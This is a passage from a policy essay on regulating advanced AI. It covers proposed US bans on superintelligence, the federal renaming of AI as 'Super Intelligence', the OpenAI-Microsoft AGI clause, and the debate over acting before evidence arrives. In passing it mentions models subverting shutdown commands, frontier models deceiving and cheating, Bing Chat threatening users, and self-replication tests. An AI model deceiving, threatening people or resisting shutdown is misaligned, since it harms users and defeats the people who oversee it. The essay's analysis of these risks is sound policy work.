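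Critics who accept the danger can still object that the definition is too vague. American courts can strike down a criminal law if people cannot tell what it forbids, and reasonable people disagree about whether current models meet this definition. The other main objection is that the United States would stop while its rivals continued. President Trump has made that argument about AI rules in general, saying he does not mind guardrails unless they put the country "in a deep second position". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, nearly the opposite of the worldwide ban that Sanders and Casar want.

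Raising the threshold to "virtually all" domains, as in Bostrom's definition, would exempt existing models from the ban. It would also let a company build a system that was superhuman at hacking, persuasion and weapons design, as long as it remained poor at enough other things. The sponsors could instead rely on their existing list of dangerous abilities for the agency to remove, such as subverting shutdown commands and launching unauthorised cyberattacks. Testers can look for these abilities without agreeing on a definition of superintelligence.

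Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not pass them first.

### How AI became "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September, in the same month that Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, President Trump ordered the executive branch to call all AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. He had tried out the name about a week earlier in a speech at the United Nations, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. After the speech, he asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior", and "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

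The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), formally Executive Order 14434, applies to letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting", according to the text quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, and the order cannot change the wording of laws.

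The order defines Super Intelligence (SI) as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Giella quotes the statute, which defines AI as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for a given set of "human-defined objectives". Congress adopted this definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. A spam filter fits the definition because it predicts which messages are unwanted and decides where to put them. A frontier model also fits. A superintelligence would fit as long as it could work towards goals that people set, but one that pursued only its own goals might not.

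Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of SI for Congress to enact and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. No proposal seems to have become public by 6 December, when Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the current one. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, since the order requires him to send the proposal to the president but does not require anyone to publish it.

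California Governor Gavin Newsom responded within a day by ordering state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from 2027 members of Congress would not call AI "SI" unless they meant a frontier language model that was near or had reached "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu can't bind his colleagues, but his usage would restore the term's usual meaning.

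Federal agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that in October the State Department extended the new term to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. Yet the department's web page on Pax Silica, an AI supply chain initiative, introduces it as an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced 12 projects to advance "Super Intelligence for science", half of which have "AI" in their names.

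Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that the Pentagon announced a project using the old terms a day after the order, and that the National Institutes of Health posted banners warning visitors that they might see both old and new terms. On 2 October, Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on the government's AI website. By 29 October, the page used the name SI.gov and did not mention AI. The order sets no date for the change, so an agency that still uses the old term has not necessarily disobeyed it.

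Politicians outside the executive branch have been slower to adopt the new term. *Trump's Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag* (Kimmins, 2026) cites a Washington Post analysis that found only one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians used it. Almost all of these politicians had adopted "Gulf of America" for the Gulf of Mexico. In early October, Trump had declared that the White House considered anyone who still used the term "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

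### Whether the word can still mark a threshold

The White House justifies the new name by arguing that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the term "artificial intelligence", and that the old name suggests machines that merely imitate human thought. The first reason is weak, because McCarthy and his colleagues already hoped in 1955 for machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence, which is more than any known system can do. The second is stronger, since a model that proves a theorem no person had proved is doing something other than imitation. But the order applies equally to spam filters, for which the old name was adequate.

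*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) points out that the president's new name for AI, "super intelligence", was already a technical term. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) mentions some experts who call the name more aspirational than accurate. When the linguist Tony Thorne asked ChatGPT which term it preferred, it chose "AI" because "SI" can "make a prediction about the future sound like a description of an existing reality" (Thorne, 2026, *Intelligence(s) rebranded*). This is a good objection, although a chatbot's preference is not evidence about policy.

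The term "SI" covers both current software and far more capable future systems, so officials can't use it to distinguish between them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention centres, meaning software of a kind that companies already sell. If the agency later acquired a system that outperformed all its staff at everything, it would also call that system SI in its documents. The official name, "Super Intelligence", differs from the older term, "superintelligence", only by a space and two capital letters, and the two sound the same in speech. Even the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" in a press release that should have used the president's spelling.

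The confusion is already affecting debate. In November, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", while Sanders was calling for a ban on superintelligence. They probably disagree, but these statements don't show it, because a person could consistently support all the software the order covers and oppose a machine that surpasses humanity. In December, Trump added that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it. The remark doesn't make clear whether he was worried about existing models or future ones.

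For now, the damage is more to communication than to law. Legislators can still define "artificial superintelligence", as both bills do, and courts will apply the definition rather than the name. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey expects the practical difficulty to fall on organisations that have to manage two vocabularies at once. For example, a supplier that sells only a simple sorting program would be giving a false answer if it said "no" when a federal questionnaire asked whether its product uses SI.

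The legal effect could grow if Congress took up a proposal from Kratsios. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the law firm Wiley expects the changes to reach laws on technical standards, semiconductors and research funding. Replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" throughout these laws would change very little. A new definition limited to the most capable systems would make "super intelligence" useful again as a threshold. But any law that used this definition would stop covering ordinary programs, such as those that screen job applicants, unless legislators kept the old definition for them.

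### When declaring AGI was worth money

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft began investing in the company in 2019 and received a licence that covered only its pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, so OpenAI could have withheld its most valuable models from its largest investor by declaring that it had.

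The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is too open to dispute when billions of dollars are at stake. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its early investors. This test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on ability. A fairly ordinary chatbot could pass if enough people paid for it, and a much more capable system might fail because it was very expensive to run.

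In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service. Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. The agreement moved the decision from OpenAI, which stood to profit from it, to the panel. But it did not include a test for AGI, so experts who held Legg's definition and those who held Hassabis's could have voted differently on the same model.

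The panel never had to decide. In April 2026, the companies announced new terms. OpenAI now shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a maximum amount, regardless of how far its technology has progressed, so declaring AGI would no longer stop the payments. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

Two companies with excellent lawyers and strong incentives to define AGI well thus ended up replacing the definition with dates. Dates were enough because the companies needed to settle how long to share the proceeds. Legislators can also use dates for some purposes, such as setting a deadline for reviewing a threshold, but a date is no use for stopping a dangerous model, which may arrive earlier.

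### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signers range from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable.

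This definition is much harder to meet than the one Sanders and Casar chose, and no existing model comes close. But a ban on development has to take effect before anyone can test the system. A company could honestly describe its next model as a better programming agent and find out afterwards what else it could do. Any law based on the statement would have to rely on something inspectors can observe earlier, such as the size of a training run or the rate at which a company's models improve.

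The law would also need a procedure for deciding whether the conditions for lifting the ban had been met. If 90 of 100 appointed experts had to agree that development was safe, eleven sceptics could keep the ban in place indefinitely, and whoever appointed the panel would largely determine the result. A simple majority would be easier to reach, but few people would call 51 votes to 49 a scientific consensus. The signers also do not specify whether public support means a vote, a poll or an act of parliament, or whether people in one country could consent to a risk that everyone else would share. A poll's result could depend heavily on its wording, as AI researchers' forecasts did.

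None of this is a serious fault in a public statement, which has to be short and general for people as different as Hinton and Bannon to sign it. The signers also considered how a ban on superintelligence should end. The Sanders-Casar summary includes an end condition only for its pause on advanced AI, which ends once the new agency has its rules in place. It gives no condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence. If a court decided that today's frontier models met the bill's definition, they would remain illegal until Congress passed another law, however safe they turned out to be.

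## Whether to act before a capability exists

A ban on superintelligence would have to take effect before anyone had built it, so legislators would have little evidence about what they were banning. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

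### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, the evidence dilemma, in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Evidence about AI's effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Waiting for it may leave people unprotected, but measures that governments adopt too early may fail and still become entrenched.

Waiting is a problem in Collingridge's dilemma because people come to depend on the technology, whereas in the evidence dilemma, serious harm may come before there is proof of the danger, even if hardly anyone uses the technology yet. The worst damage from a model that could help design a pathogen might come within weeks of its release.

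Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that companies keep to themselves. One such gap is that tests can miss important faults. In one study, language models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, but they scored about as well as other models on standard tests. Better science would help with such gaps but would not make companies disclose what they know.

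Evidence of a danger sometimes arrives in time to act on it. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release rather than wait for proof. Bengio told Transformer in February 2026 that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The first signs of deception and cheating by frontier models had appeared in the previous 12 months.

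### The case for acting early

People who want governments to act early argue that capabilities may grow faster than laws can follow. If METR's latest trend holds, the time horizon will double five times during the SAFE bill's 18-month delay, making it 32 times as long. It would grow about 18-fold at METR's slower estimate of 131 days per doubling, and about sixfold if each doubling took seven months. The argument therefore does not depend on the fastest trend, although it would fail if progress stalled.

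A horizon 32 times as long does not make a model 32 times as dangerous. Some laws also hardly become outdated as AI improves. A ban on apps that make fake nude images works the same way however good the apps become. Rules about how developers build models become outdated much faster. American and European thresholds are based on the number of operations used before a model's release, but developers have since found that they can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make the thresholds less effective.

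The next premise is that some harms cannot be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A good record so far may give little warning of a disaster. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. Even if the chance of disaster had been one in four per launch, a shuttle would have had about a one in 13 chance of surviving nine launches. But people can correct or compensate for many of AI's harms, so this premise justifies early action only against the few that are both severe and permanent.

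Lastly, governments need time to prepare, because inspectors must be trained, tests developed, and technical standards written for companies. A lack of standards delayed the EU's high-risk rules. The California report on frontier AI by Bommasani and colleagues also argues that early choices tend to last. For example, the internet's designers made technical decisions that persisted after the risks became apparent.

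This last premise is the strongest of the three, but it supports building institutions more than banning anything. Officials who have learned to test models for hacking ability can turn to another danger if hacking proves manageable, whereas the legislature has to revise a detailed ban on the wrong technique.

### The case for waiting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against drastic early measures. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It separates four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, their adoption by users and their spread through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades because each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen.

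*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which gives governments many chances to intervene after a capability appears. It also distinguishes making a capability available from getting people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

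Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust forecasts of AI's effects, even when forecasts of the technology prove accurate. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted the technology of the following years with what they call eerie accuracy, but his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections but few expected chatbots to feed users' delusions, so a law written in advance could easily have addressed only the first problem. A review in the online law journal Jotwell takes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to mean that new laws against catastrophic harm from AGI would "aim for the wrong targets and solve the wrong problems".

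Even with a poor forecast, officials can sometimes justify acting early by asking how likely a disaster would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of disaster is above 1 / (0.5 × 500), or 0.4 percent. A halt to AI development that had the same effect but cost $200 billion a year would be worth it only if the chance were above 80 percent. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent would both buy the safeguard and reject the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasts are therefore a much stronger argument against expensive measures than against cheap ones.

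In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure "extraordinary" if it restricts an activity before there is evidence of harm, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They were replying to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks that its unpredictable dangers justify keeping some products off the market.

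They give two examples of overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any information online about making bombs. Congress eventually passed a narrower version covering people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted the export restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

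Early rules can also protect the companies that already dominate a market. A $20 million licence would cost 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20 percent for one with revenue of $100 million. Restrictions on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would remove some of the remaining competition. The economy would then rely on fewer models, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it.

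Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions would keep dangerous abilities from criminals for long. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and by their estimate open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Software companies protected the early internet by paying people to report flaws and repairing programs faster, without restricting access to computers. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whether or not a customer used AI to design them. RAND adds that resilience could give countries an advantage, since those that adopt AI later but manage its risks better could eventually overtake the pioneers.

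Resilience is good policy in most futures, but it cannot help after a disaster from which nobody recovers. It also depends on governments doing things they often do badly. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is poor at passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating agencies, and has invested little in resilience so far. If a country rejects restrictions because resilience would work better, but then fails to fund resilience, it has neither restrictions nor resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that even a delay of a few months could be valuable if defenders used it to repair their systems.

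### What the events of 2026 changed

The events of 2026 affect some of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises and leave others untouched.

| Premise | Relevant events of 2026 | Effect on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads more slowly than researchers improve it | OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of research tasks of two to four hours in October | Supported |
| AI is nowhere close to improving itself | METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI | Weakened |
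| Forecasts are weak | Prominent forecasters moved their dates by a year or more | Supported, though recent forecasts have more often been too cautious |
| Early rules may restrict the wrong thing | Most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, below California's threshold | Supported |
| Resilience helps in most futures | Nothing decisive | Untouched |

The table omits AI's well-known mathematical proofs because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for them. They wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. This is consistent, but it means only evidence about AI's use and effects, such as employment, can test most of their argument. They report Thompson's finding that in May 2026 US economic growth was still average and unemployment was below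 5 percent, which fits their expectations.

In a footnote to their guide, they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong altogether. People still direct AI research at Anthropic, so recursive self-improvement has not happened, but METR's estimate makes it hard to maintain that it is nowhere close. They argue that even a self-improving system would face limits outside itself, such as laws and the need to win over users. Those limits would slow its effect on the economy much more than its ability to help an attacker.

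Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their 2026 essay that an attacker does not have to wait for companies to reorganise around AI. Slow diffusion is therefore a reason for patience about job losses, but not about cyberattacks or pathogens. Against these threats, they rely on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do. AI has found flaws in Linux and drafted repairs, which is encouraging, but people still have to install them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

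### What counts as evidence

Officials who agree to wait for evidence may still disagree about what counts as evidence. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, saying the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. That year, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

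Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. Existing evidence is also biased, because researchers study what they can measure and companies disclose what suits them. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so other developers could not learn from it. Developers can easily find and remove a model's openly prejudiced statements, but subtler prejudice in how it describes people often remains. Regulators who responded only to existing evidence would neglect problems that are hard to study.

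Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" on tobacco. They found that five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies, including Meta and several start-ups, that were not disclosed in the article. A note was later added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not specify those affiliations.

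The complaint about undisclosed ties is fair, but the comparison with tobacco is only partly apt. By 1965, strong evidence already showed that smoking causes cancer, and the industry was trying to cast doubt on it. For the most extreme risks of AI, much of the evidence does not yet exist, so someone can ask for more in good faith. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as part of one camp.

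The California report, which Newsom requested after his veto, takes a broader view of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues include historical comparisons, simulations and attempts to make a model misbehave, as well as harms that have already occurred. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. However, that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and there is no comparable theory for predicting what the next AI model will do. A prediction can therefore be good evidence, but each prediction about AI needs its own support.

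They also recommend focusing on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This keeps regulators from blaming AI for information that is already available in any library. But a test of marginal risk compares people who have AI with people who don't, so it can only measure existing models. Casper and colleagues note that estimates of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative.

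In practice, both sides want governments to start in much the same way, by making companies produce more evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 policies for this purpose and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do more. Bommasani and colleagues recommend disclosure, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. The people on the two sides also overlap. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), a later article by Bommasani and others. That article has 20 authors, including Narayanan and eight people who led, wrote or advised on the California report. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

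They still disagree about what to do if better evidence does not come in time. A disclosure law can reveal that a company is worried about its next model, but legislators must still decide whether worry alone justifies stopping the model.

### Whether law can keep pace

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) asked European experts about this in a two-round Policy Delphi, a survey designed to bring out disagreement as well as consensus. In the first round, in April and May 2024, 18 of 22 respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. Only about a third expected the AI Act's risk-based approach to remain suitable as general-purpose models improved, and most of the others were neutral.

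In the second round, 18 people answered a question about what would keep European rules up to date. Of these, 84 percent considered enough resources for enforcement important, and 78 percent considered powers to amend the rules without a new law important. Only half said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, although the EU increasingly uses them to keep rules up to date. One respondent argued that law does not have to keep up with new technologies, because it sets out a society's values and the technologies should adapt to them.

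These are the views of a small and unbalanced group. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts and heard from 29, most of them academics, officials or people at think tanks and NGOs. Two responses in the first round and one in the second came from industry, which may help explain why 80 percent of second-round respondents opposed relying on self-regulation. The experts also answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026. Still, the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules supports their emphasis on implementation, since the law's text was ready.

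### What the intermediate tools cost

Governments have many options between banning a capability and waiting for it to arrive. Fist and Khan argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that some preparation makes sense even though the effects of fully automated AI research are uncertain. They think there is good evidence of rapid progress towards it, but are less sure how much it would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be.

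Disclosure is usually the cheapest tool, but companies still have to pay staff to write reports, and publishing too much can reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Governments also need people who can understand the reports. Bengio and colleagues note that several jurisdictions have introduced disclosure and incident reporting, but too recently for anyone to know how useful they are. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people with opposing views of AI agree on transparency and audits, but that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on them when they wrote in 2026.

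Incident reports provide evidence of harms that companies might otherwise keep quiet. Bommasani and colleagues expect that existing agencies could often respond to these reports without new powers over AI. But incident reports cannot warn of a disaster that has no smaller precedents, and a rise in their number may only mean that people have become better at reporting. Officials who rely on press coverage instead also get a distorted picture because, as Xavier notes, media attention to AI incidents varies greatly by subject and over time.

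A review clause requires officials to reconsider a rule on a fixed date. Xavier recommends reviews every three or six months for public bodies that use AI. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would grow about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. Frequent reviews keep rules current but make it harder for companies to plan, and each one gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the rules. A regulator with few staff may spend more time reviewing rules than enforcing them.

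An expiry clause goes further than a review clause, because the rule lapses unless legislators renew it. This guards against the entrenchment that Narayanan and Kapoor fear, since a badly aimed law ends without a repeal vote, but a deadlocked legislature can also let a good law lapse. Expiry therefore suits burdensome restrictions based on uncertain forecasts better than basic duties such as reporting accidents. For a duty that nearly everyone accepts, a review without automatic expiry gives most of the benefit with less risk.

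Standby powers let officials act quickly once a specified event occurs. Xavier suggests deciding in advance which abilities or incidents would trigger outside review, tighter access or suspension. This lets legislators debate the measure calmly instead of writing it during a crisis. The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute threshold is a mild example, since Parliament and the Council can object.

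Stronger powers are easier to abuse. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying case of official control over AI companies. A legislature can limit the danger by requiring published reasons, allowing a quick appeal to a court, and ending each emergency order after a few weeks unless legislators vote to extend it. These checks take time, which matters if a model is already spreading. Standby powers are also useless if nobody notices the trigger, so a government has to pay for monitoring even in years when it doesn't use the powers.

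International bodies can share the cost of monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on more than 100 experts, gives governments a common account of the evidence but makes no policy recommendations. Its main drawback is delay. The 2026 edition covered evidence published before December 2025, and its findings on AI agents were out of date within months.

The United Nations General Assembly created a broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe any. The panel gives countries without their own testing institutes a source of advice that no single government or company controls. It faces the same problem of delay, and its worldwide membership may make it harder to agree on clear conclusions.

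The experts in the European Delphi rated the UN well below standards bodies and treaties as a forum for cooperation on AI. But they answered a year before the UN panel existed, and a forum that is too slow to negotiate rules may still be good at assessing evidence, such as the conflicting Chinese tests of self-replication. The panel would depend on companies for access to the unreleased models that matter most to decisions about future capabilities.
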